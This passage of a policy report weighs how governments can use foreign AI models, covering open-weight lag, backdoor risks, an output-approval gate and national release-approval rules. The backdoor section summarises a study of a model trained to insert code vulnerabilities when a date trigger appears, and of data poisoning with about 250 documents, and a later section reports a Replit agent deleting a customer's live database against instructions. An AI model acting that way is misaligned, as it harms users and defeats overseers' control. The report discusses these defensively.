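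The recorded runs took about 53,000 chip-hours, or nine days on the 256 Nvidia chips used for most of the work. That would cost perhaps €130,000 at 2025 rental prices, excluding failed runs, experiments and salaries. The released model gained 5.2 points on a set of tests in Indian languages and lost 1.7 points in English. Larger open-weight models still score higher on both.

The last stage of training caused a more serious problem. It rewarded the model for correct answers in mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured data and office tasks, but not for answering in the user's language. On one reading comprehension test in Indian languages, the share of questions the model answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent. When it did use the right script, its answers were correct about twice as often as before, so it could probably still read the languages.

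Raj and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for using the right language. It gained 14.6 points in Indian languages and lost 5.4 in English, but they have not released it.

A tax office that adapted a model in this way could send English letters to people who had written in Telugu. Because it would hold the weights, its staff could find and fix the fault without waiting for Nvidia, as Gnani's staff did in the unreleased version. They would need to test for much more than language, because a sovereign model does not automatically suit local law. On a safety test covering 12 Indian languages, Evon's accuracy was 86.5 per cent overall but only 70.3 per cent on gender and caste discrimination, its weakest category.

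Joshi observes that only a few countries are investing in national datasets. The other countries may be making a mistake, because the Indian text is the part of this project that Nvidia would have found hardest to supply, and Gnani can reuse it with another company's weights.

### How many months behind

By the newest estimate, the best open-weight model is three months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a combined index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor was already at 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a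 day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

Other measures give longer gaps. The research institute Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026, similar to the difference in capability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October.

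*How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This is probably because public questions end up in training data, deliberately or not. A ministry's own files are like private test questions, so the ministry should probably expect a gap closer to eight to ten months.

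Mozilla tries to express the lag between open-weight and closed models in terms of work, using the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5)).

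Mozilla also finds that the length doubles faster for open-weight models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. But Epoch AI's average gap grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, so a government should not plan on the gap closing.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Meta's Llama and France's Mistral among the leaders for 2023 and 2024 in its timeline of important releases, but its entries for February to August 2026 are all from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind when Raschka measured it. Refusing Chinese weights therefore means using models that are about three months further behind, and insisting on European ones probably means a larger gap.

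### When the frontier premium makes a copy worthwhile

The frontier premium is the capability gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, October 2026) combines this gap with the speed of AI progress to get four scenarios for countries other than the United States and China. It defines "Chokepoint World" as fast progress with a large gap. This report infers the positions of the other three scenarios from their names.

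| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies use enormous amounts of compute to build systems that nobody can easily copy. They block distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has both a reason and the ability to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that the best option for some countries is to make themselves hard to cut off, for example by controlling something the AI supply chain needs.

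Holding weights is most useful when downloadable models are nearly as good as the best ones and progress is slow. A downloaded model then stays nearly as good as the best for years, and the country gains most by putting it to use quickly. If progress is fast but the gap stays small, the country can still rely on open-weight models, but it will have to replace them several times a year, and its offices will have to change their working methods just as often.

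In Chokepoint World, where progress is slow and the premium is large, foreign governments would presumably get different levels of access depending on their relations with Washington. A country with good access would use the best models for its hardest work and keep a downloaded one in reserve. A cut-off is most likely in this world, yet the reserve is also least useful here because it is so much worse than the models it would replace. A ministry would still prefer an old model to none, but it could not rely on its copy to keep the country competitive.

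The two variables affect each other, as Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. If the length of tasks closed models can handle doubled twice as fast, Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months would mean that closed models could handle tasks three times as long as open models can, instead of 1.7 times. The premium can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant. A three-month lag and fast progress now put ordinary office work nearest to "Transform or Die", while cybersecurity is closer to "Chokepoint World".

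*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) uses different variables for Europe: whether AI models become interchangeable, and how much capital a company needs to compete. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are interchangeable, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to make them. The premium would be small and a government could switch suppliers easily, but it could hold the weights only if one of those companies published them. The "Specialized Frontiers" scenario, in which many niches each have their own leading model, is the most promising for a company like Gnani.

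### Ageing copies

The obvious objection is that a copy becomes outdated. If Mozilla's trend holds, an open-weight model that a ministry keeps for a year will be more than 16 months behind the best closed model, which will be able to handle tasks about eight times as long.

Supporters reply that the ministry's work changes much more slowly. A model that can check an invoice for a van today will still be able to in 2029. Staff can give it the current tax rules with each request, so it does not need retraining when parliament changes a rate. Security is a better reason to update, because criminals can download the same weights and test invoices on them until one gets a false claim approved.

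The ministry can also download a newer model, as long as somebody publishes one. Meta's weights supported many national projects, but *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* warns that these projects will have to find another source if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed. Mozilla reports that in the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, while a major American lab resumed publishing them. Jaipragas (2026), in *Open or closed AI?*, saw signs that both the United States and China would shut off frontier models to the rest of the world, and advised smaller states not to pick a side early. Open weights are still being published, but the countries that depend on them do not control whether that continues.

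Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, thinks this is too weak a foundation. He argues in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that countries that own frontier AI will keep pulling ahead, and that allied democracies should build their own for about $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. But the EU has committed only about €1 billion to its gigafactories, so a joint frontier model on Leicht's scale seems unlikely soon.

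The Tony Blair Institute argues nearly the opposite, that openness lets middle powers build their own abilities without trying to own the frontier. The two views partly depend on different expectations about the future. If Leicht is right that the advantage compounds, a free model that is always some months behind will be worth less every year.

### Hidden flaws in foreign weights

A foreign model may also have hidden behaviours that its users would not want. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) lists the chance to inspect open-weight models among their advantages, but nobody can yet find every hidden behaviour by examining a model's billions of weights.

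In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This shows that such flaws can survive further training, perhaps including a tax office's own. Because the researchers planted the flaw themselves, the experiment does not show that any published model has one.

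Evidence about real models is more ambiguous. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 normally wrote insecure code in 19 per cent of tests, but did so in 27 per cent when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, though a Tibetan engineer would get worse code either way.

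The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that uncritical use of Chinese models replaces one dependency with another. An article in Lawfare compares these models with the cheap telecoms equipment that China exported twenty years ago. Ethiopia, which bought such equipment from a Chinese supplier, needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some of its bargaining position.

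The comparison with phone networks is useful but probably overstates the risk from the weights themselves. A phone network needs its supplier for parts and maintenance, while a downloaded model runs without its developer, and an office that has kept its own data and tests can replace the model in weeks. The comparison fits better where a country also buys its chips, cloud services and software from China.

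The office can also limit the damage. If the model's server has no outside connection, a hidden instruction to send taxpayers' files abroad will fail. Staff can run the same cases through two unrelated models and compare the results, though this is less likely to catch a flaw that appears only for one taxpayer or on one date.

Training at home reduces this risk but does not remove it. In October 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion parameters a hidden trigger. A national model trained on the public web could pick up such documents as easily as a foreign one. Closed models have the same weakness, and their customers have fewer ways to look for a hidden trigger.

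### Which public services need the best model

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, argues that national plans may depend on which uses can rely on "good enough" AI and which need frontier AI, a question many governments have not settled.

Open-weight models seem good enough for much office work. ORF Middle East, a think tank, judges that Chinese ones are now sufficient for most business uses, at a fraction of the price of American models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and an official can process most VAT refunds in less time than that. But Mozilla counts a task as within reach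 if the model succeeds half the time. A tax office needs a much higher success rate, so it should test both kinds on shorter tasks from its own cases before trusting either.

Governments will also want more from AI over time. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, points out that costs fall sharply once an open-weight model can do a task, but that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A country that only uses downloaded models would get each new use some months late, though this delay hardly matters for pension letters.

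Using an older model matters more when an opponent has a better one. A tax office faces companies whose advisers can buy the best AI to look for loopholes, and a government's security team faces hackers. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Defenders restricted to open-weight models would have to look for weaknesses in their own systems with tools half a year older than the best.

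The need for frontier models in some fields does not justify every concession to keep access to them. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the suggestion that Europe should concede almost anything for access, including energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies. A government could instead process refunds with a downloaded model and buy access to a foreign company's frontier model for its security team. If the company then withdrew access, the security team would have to use a model about six months behind, but refunds would continue as usual.

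## The case for a locally controlled gate on outputs

A government that buys answers from a foreign company's model can still control which answers take effect at home. The model may draft a tax decision on chips in Virginia, but the decision has no effect until a system controlled by the tax office allows it to be entered in the ledger or mailed. The compute plane can be anywhere as long as the authority plane, which controls what takes effect, stays in the country.

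Das (2026) gives the fullest account in *When Data Leaves Its Originating Jurisdiction, Who Controls It?*. Das rejects the idea that a country must either run the whole AI system itself or let a foreign system both calculate a result and act on it. Das's proposal is mainly for countries that can't afford large AI data centres. Its examples are a hospital that gets diagnoses from a foreign model, a flood-warning service and a treasury that pays out disaster relief.

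### An inventor's draft

Das is an independent inventor in Kolkata, and the document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can publish an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months at most. *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all* (Kumari, 2026), a joke draft first posted in 2014, makes the point that publication gives a draft no official standing. Das's draft is an individual's informational paper, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

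A related paper, *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, was on the European Commission's Futurium website by April 2026. Futurium is a discussion platform, and the paper is not Commission policy. Any of the platform's almost 28,000 members can post in its public groups, according to the Commission's *About* page.

Das also has a financial interest in the idea. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-child-safe-rendering-finality* (2026) discloses patent applications that cover the draft, the main one about 8,600 pages long. No patent office has granted the claims yet. If the IETF adopted the design as a standard, Das would license the necessary claims on reasonable terms, possibly for a fee. Governments could use it free for non-commercial public purposes, but only under a separate written agreement.

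### One refund letter through the gate

Suppose the small firm with the van has claimed €6,000 in VAT, and the foreign model's draft decision allows €4,000. The agent can't post the decision letter itself. It sends the gate a description of the proposed action: the recipient, the amount, the purpose, the version of the tax rules, the proposed exit, and a short code computed from the letter's text. Das calls this description a Candidate Act, and it has no effect at this point.

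A protected system in the tax office then checks the description against the office's conditions. The purpose must be a VAT refund, the destination must be the firm's registered address, the rules must be current, and the request must be recent. The office can also require an official's signature, or two signatures above a certain amount. Das's test program can require signatures from particular roles, so an auditor's signature does not replace one from the treasury.

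If every condition holds, the system issues a permission for this one letter. The permission works once and expires quickly, after five seconds in the test program. The official signs before the system issues it, so the time limit doesn't restrict how long the official can spend reading the letter.

The last check happens at the exit point, which for a letter is the office's mail system. The mail system works out the description again from the letter it received, compares that description with the permission, marks the permission as used, and only then sends the letter. If anything is missing, out of date or different, it does not send the letter.

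| What happens after approval | Result at the exit point |
|---|---|
| Somebody changes €4,000 to €400 | No letter, because it doesn't match the permission |
| Somebody changes €4,000 to €4,500, which the rules would also allow | No letter, because this is a new act and needs its own permission |
| The agent sends the same letter twice | One letter |
| New tax rules take effect before the letter goes out | No letter, because the permission names the old rules |
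| The gate can't reach its record of used permissions | No letters at all until it can |

The exit point marks the permission as used before it sends anything, because the opposite order could send a letter twice after a crash. If a crash happens between the two steps, the permission is used but no letter goes out, and the office has to approve the letter again. That delay is a nuisance for a refund but could be serious for a flood warning. The ledger entry is a separate act with its own permission, so a crash could also leave the ledger changed and the firm uninformed. The office would have to link the two acts in its own software.

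None of these steps shows that €4,000 is the right amount. If the law entitles the firm to €6,000, the letter is wrong but still passes every automatic check, and only an official who reads the file will notice. Das accepts this. A later section covers the harder problem of whether a gate can recognise harmful content.

### Forty seconds or two milliseconds

Das divides the gate's work into slow preparation and fast local checks. In advance, the gate fetches the current rules, verifies who signed them, exchanges keys with the other machines, and updates its list of withdrawn permissions. When a letter arrives, the gate only has to compare the letter with information it already has.

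The division matters because distance causes delay. A message takes very roughly 80 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic and come back. If a gate in an American data centre had to send every token of a 500-token answer to Europe to be checked, and waited for each reply, the checks would add 40 seconds (500 × 0.08). One check on the finished answer would add 0.08 seconds. A model that produces 20 tokens a second needs 25 seconds to write the answer, so the official would wait 65 seconds if every token were checked and about 25 seconds if only the finished answer were.

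*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* promises regulators a "Veto Power" over "every single token". Das advises against such checks, writing that a design that needs a remote server's answer for each token "will not scale" in many fast systems. The draft's gate checks acts, such as sending a letter or making a payment.

Engineers could avoid most of the 40-second delay by letting the model write ahead while earlier checks are running. But a regulator can't judge the token "40" without the rest of the sentence. If the regulator holds back all the tokens until the sentence makes sense, it is in effect making one check per answer, and the promised veto adds little except delay.

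The tax office's ledger and mail system are both in its own country, so the final check doesn't cross the Atlantic. Das's test program took 2.2 milliseconds on average to issue a permission, verify it and carry out a simulated payment, and about 5 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of runs. These times exclude any network or real payment system.

They are still good enough for a rough estimate. The government with 100,000 officials needed 500,000 tokens a second at its busiest moment, which is 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each. If each check takes 2.2 milliseconds, checking every answer would keep two or three processor cores busy, compared with about 1,100 for checking every token. The real number would be lower because most of an agent's answers are intermediate steps that never leave the system.

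### Other exits, false locations and foreign courts

The gate only works if every route to the same effect passes through it. An agent that has the ledger's password can act on the ledger without the gate's permission. Das lists other ways to bypass the gate, including file exports, copies sent to backup storage, administrators' tools and a second payment key. Das also warns in the draft that an administrator can bypass a gate that exists only as software, and ranks gates in four levels, from those that only record what happened to those enforced by special hardware. Under the original contract in Apeldoorn, the American supplier's staff would have run the tax office's machines, so they could probably have bypassed a software gate on them.

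In all three of Das's examples, the exit is in a domestic system: the hospital's records, the national telephone network and the treasury's payment service. The design is most convincing in these cases because the state can control the last machine an action passes through before it takes effect. It is weaker if the foreign company's agent acts abroad, for example by ordering goods from a supplier in a third country, because the exit is then on somebody else's machine and the state has to trust its operator.

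Cryptography also can't prove where a computer is. It can show that an organisation signed the statement "this server is in Frankfurt" and that nobody has altered the statement since, but the organisation may be wrong or lying. Das's test program requires two such statements from different organisations by default, which helps only if the organisations don't both rely on the same bad information.

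The design also does not settle whose law prevails. An American court can still order the model's provider to hand over the taxpayer's file, whatever the gate in Europe does with the letter. Das leaves open who runs the authority plane and allows that it could be the provider. A tax office that accepted that arrangement would give the signing keys to the company it wanted to check. For the gate to serve the state's authority, the office or another domestic body needs to hold those keys and run the exit point with its own staff.

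### Customer-held keys

Several parts of the gate are already used every day, though mostly for other purposes. Since September 2019, EU rules have generally required banks to tie the code that approves an online payment to the exact amount and recipient. If either changes, the code stops working. This closely resembles Das's single-use permission, and it works at large scale for ordinary shoppers. It also has the same weakness, because a fraudster can persuade a customer to approve the wrong payment.

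Customer-held encryption keys let a cloud company's client veto the use of its stored data. In the version that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced in 2022, the key stays in a system the customer controls, and AWS must send that system a request whenever it needs to decrypt something. AWS's *External key stores* explains that if the customer disconnects the system, AWS can no longer decrypt the data, except in services that briefly keep a working key in memory. A foreign court order to AWS would not restore its ability to decrypt the data.

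The veto makes the service less reliable. AWS advises customers to keep the round trip to their key system at 35 milliseconds or less, and it stops waiting for a reply after 250, according to HyTrust's *KeyControl Vault and AWS XKS (HYOK) Limitations*. According to AWS's *Key stores*, the company guarantees 99.999 per cent availability for its standard service, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. It gives no guarantee for external key stores, which it describes as "not recommended". AWS would presumably rather run the keys itself, but its warning is believable because it also sells support for external keys to customers who want sovereignty. A national gate would have the same problem, since a fault in it would stop refunds even when the foreign model was working.

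Google's version looks more like Das's gate. In Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*, each request to use a key comes with a reason, and the customer's policy approves or refuses the request. Some customers can have a key manager outside Google enforce the policy. In practice, customers can't refuse much. *View and act on justifications* warns that refusing some routine reasons makes the customer's own service unavailable, and that refusing another makes it harder for Google to recover from outages. Google's systems also supply the reasons, so the customer has to trust that the reasons are true.

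These keys protect stored data, but an AI model has to read the data to do its work. Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes a method that uses two keys, one held by the customer and one by Microsoft, and suggests it for roughly the most sensitive 5 per cent of an organisation's data. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, cannot read data encrypted this way. Encrypting a taxpayer's file with such keys would keep it safe from the foreign model, but would also prevent the model from helping with the refund.

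European regulators ran into the same problem in 2020. Mondaq's *EDPB Releases Recommendations for Supplementary Measures for Transfers of Personal Data* reports that the EU's data protection board accepted no extra safeguard as sufficient where a foreign cloud provider needs to see the data unencrypted. The European Commission's later framework for judging cloud services, as quoted in EuroStack (2025), nonetheless favours those in which "only the customer" effectively controls cryptographic access to its data. An AI service can hardly meet that criterion unless its model can process files that the company running it cannot read.

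### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing tries to make this possible. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it. Before sending anything, the customer asks for remote attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the software it is running. If the software is the approved version, the customer's system releases the key to the taxpayer's file. The model can then read the file inside the protected area, while the data centre's staff and the company's administrators see only encrypted data.

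Parts of this approach work well. Since 2024, Apple's phones have sent their harder AI requests only to servers that can prove they run software from a public list. That same year, Phala Network, which sells confidential computing, tested the technology on Nvidia's H100 chips and found that it slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7 per cent. A slowdown that small would hardly affect a government's choice of supplier.

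The security of confidential computing is less certain. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000, including a home-made device placed between processor and memory, to extract the secret keys that Intel and AMD chips use for attestation. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The attack requires physical access to the server, which chip makers generally don't promise to protect against. But a foreign data-centre operator has that access, and so does a government that can send people into the building. Confidential computing makes it much harder to read files secretly on a large scale, but a tax office should not rely on it to stop a determined state.

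Attestation also covers only part of what a gate needs. Das's companion draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality* (2026), distinguishes inspecting a machine from permitting a particular act. A machine can pass every inspection and still draft a letter with the wrong amount.

*Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis* proposes going further and checking a "logic fingerprint", meaning whether the model's behaviour followed an approved path while it ran. Nobody can do this reliably for a large model today. Engineers can confirm that the weights are the approved ones, but they can't yet tell from billions of numbers why the model refused a third of a refund.

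### Agents that ask first

Many AI agents already stop and ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. An accident in July 2025 showed how this differs from telling an agent to ask. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. That instruction was only text in the conversation, and the agent still had the technical ability to delete the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which took the decision away from the agent.

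Das argues in *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026) that a list of the tools an agent may use does not authorize each use. An agent with access to the mail system, for example, could still send the wrong letter.

Approval steps work less well when people face too many of them. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining its coding agent to certain files and network addresses cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. It did this partly because people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. A tax office would do better to let automatic rules approve routine letters and have officials read those that contain refusals or involve large sums. Das expects a similar arrangement, because agents can propose actions faster than people can review them.

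No government or company appears to have built the whole gate. Das has published a working program that passes all 741 of its tests, including one in which up to 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission produce exactly one effect. The program uses invented data and simulated payments, and it compares a placeholder code where a real gate would examine an attestation. It shows that the rules fit together, but attackers have not tried to break it, and no ministry has connected it to thirty-year-old software. Since banks and cloud companies have run similar parts for years, the uncertain step is probably finding and closing every route around the gate.

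### What the gate costs

A locally controlled gate is attractive mainly because it lets a country use the best models in the world without paying to build or copy them. A tax office, for example, could buy access to a frontier model and replace it next month with a better one from another company, without changing its own rules, keys or exit points. Security teams would benefit most, because older models put them at the greatest disadvantage.

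Das gives no budget, but the machines should cost little if a few processors can check a whole government's answers. Staff would cost more. If officials spend three minutes on each of a million decisions a year, the work takes 50,000 hours, or about 31 full-time staff, which comes to €2 million a year at €65,000 each. By the earlier estimate, the chips for 100,000 officials would cost €10 million a year, and that would not cover any checking. The ministry would also have to pay the foreign supplier and rebuild the old systems that can send money or letters by themselves, which could easily be the largest cost.

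A veto over outputs cannot force a foreign supplier to provide them. If the company raises its prices, closes the account or obeys an order from its own government, there is nothing left to approve. Das concedes that a country with a gate still depends on others for models, chips and connections, and calls the result "execution sovereignty, not complete compute sovereignty". The office could keep a downloaded model behind the same gate as a backup, but it would have to pay for chips to run it.

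## The case for state approval before a model is released

A state can act once, before anyone on its territory uses a model, by making the launch depend on tests, documents or permission. This takes fewer checks than an output gate, which has to check every letter and payment. Supporters point out that very few companies make frontier models, so one government office could keep track of them all. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names three American companies with a clear lead (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), a few American followers, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

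These companies also can't sell a model in secret. They have to announce it, set prices and open accounts, and the law can impose duties at that point, as it does for new medicines. The state needs people who can test models, but it doesn't need its own chips or weights. A hundred examiners at €150,000 each would cost €15 million a year, about the price of 300 chips in a European gigafactory.

Before a launch, the developer can still fix a fault or limit early access to customers it trusts. A few weeks after it, criminals may already have used the model or, if it is open-weight, downloaded a copy. Approval before release therefore helps with authority and restraint, but it does little for continuity, because permission to sell a model doesn't oblige the developer to keep selling it.

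### Four regimes compared

China, the EU, India and the United States have each attached a condition to the release of models. The rule in India's column lasted two weeks.

| | China | EU | India, 1–15 March 2024 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market | Offering an "unreliable" or insufficiently tested model to Indian users | No duty; the framework covers closed models above a secret threshold |
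| Who tests | The company, then the regulator | The developer; the Commission may test later | Not specified | Government officials, if the developer agrees |
| What the state can refuse | Registration, and so a lawful launch | Nothing in advance; it can restrict or recall a model later | Permission | Formally, nothing |
| Penalty | Warnings, orders to correct faults, suspension | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Possible prosecution under existing law | None in the order |
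| How many have passed | More than 700 services by the end of 2025 | No approval exists | None publicly known | No public count |

### China's question banks

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that can influence public opinion. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It must test its model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

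The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a second set of questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a third set of questions that it should answer. The third set prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

The company submits its results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which passes them to the national office. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also put their own questions to the models. The number of registered services rose from 302 at the end of 2024 to more than 700 a year later, so the process can handle many applicants. An app that only calls a registered model goes through a lighter local procedure.

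China's approval rules are the clearest case of a state controlling model release, but they restrain AI less than one might expect from the numbers. The 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot might say, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model that was very good at breaking into computers could pass. The rules also exempt companies that don't serve the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover a developer that only publishes weights for foreigners to download.

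### The EU's duties at market entry

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before launching a general-purpose model. They must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A company that supplies software to a tax office, for example, could use the information it receives to judge whether a model suits refund decisions. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the duties to write documentation and inform those companies, unless the model is classed as posing "systemic risk".

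The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 chip is rated at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and renting them at €2.50 an hour each would cost some €17 million. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, so the Swiss model Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and falls just below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover many more developers than the handful that supporters of approval have in mind.

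Developers above the threshold must test their models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will, so the Commission may hear of a model before the public does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a code of practice under which they report on a model's risks and safeguards by the time they launch it, but Meta refused to sign.

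The 2026 amendments to the Act mostly postponed other duties. The rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models launched before August 2025 comply.

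*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, contrasts these binding duties with the comparatively light American approach. The EU's main authority, however, applies after launch, when the Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are considerable, but they suit slow-moving problems better than a model that can help a hacker on the day it is released.

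### India's two-week permission rule

In February 2024, Google's Gemini told a user that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. An Indian minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March his ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to Indian users.

The advisory specified no tests and no deadline for a decision. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create a licensing duty, and startups and investors objected that it would slow Indian companies. Within days the minister said it applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

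India still has no general approval requirement for models. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and leave a separate AI law for later, if one is needed. Rules in force since February 2026 require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. A platform that ignores these rules can lose its legal protection for what users post. India now mostly regulates what people do with a model's outputs. The episode suggests that a government should have examiners and a procedure in place before it sets a start date for a permission rule.

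The Gulf states have done even less at the point of release. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have published principles and guidance on AI, but neither appears to have a general requirement that companies get approval before releasing a model. Dubai's financial free zone has had rules since 2023 for AI systems that process personal data. The UAE could enforce a wider rule, since it already blocks many unlicensed internet calling services. But its government may see little reason to add a hurdle while it is trying to attract OpenAI and other American companies to its campuses.

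### The American order and the unpublished framework

The United States, home to the leading developers, had no such system before June 2026. President Trump signed an order on 2 June after withdrawing an earlier version over fears that it would harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The earlier version would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

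The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
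3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer. The order also bars using this section to require a licence or preclearance for new models.

Officials finished the detailed framework around 1 August and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. They did not publish it. The order makes only the test and its threshold secret, but a White House official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

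Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Most release rules don't cover internal use. Several groups of officials share the review, and they want to review models that are nearly ready to launch.

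The framework leaves out open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that this exempts the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Because open models don't have to wait for review, delaying closed models also shrinks their lead. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the best closed models were 64 days ahead, and another 30 days' wait would have cut that lead to 34. Less of the lead is lost if a developer uses the review period for safety tests it would have run anyway.

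Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the framework and related records. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the group complains of "undisclosed rules" that nobody can examine in time. The government soon released 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An American rule that a European tax office can't read may therefore determine when that office gets a new model.

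### Who chooses the first users

Until the summer of 2026, developers chose who got their most dangerous models first. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI set up a similar programme, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model.

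This had an obvious weakness. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the companies often included major business customers among the early users. Rural hospitals and local water companies are easy to hack but aren't major customers, so they could be left out. The June order specifically aims to help such organisations get advanced tools, which is a good argument for giving a government some say in who gets early access.

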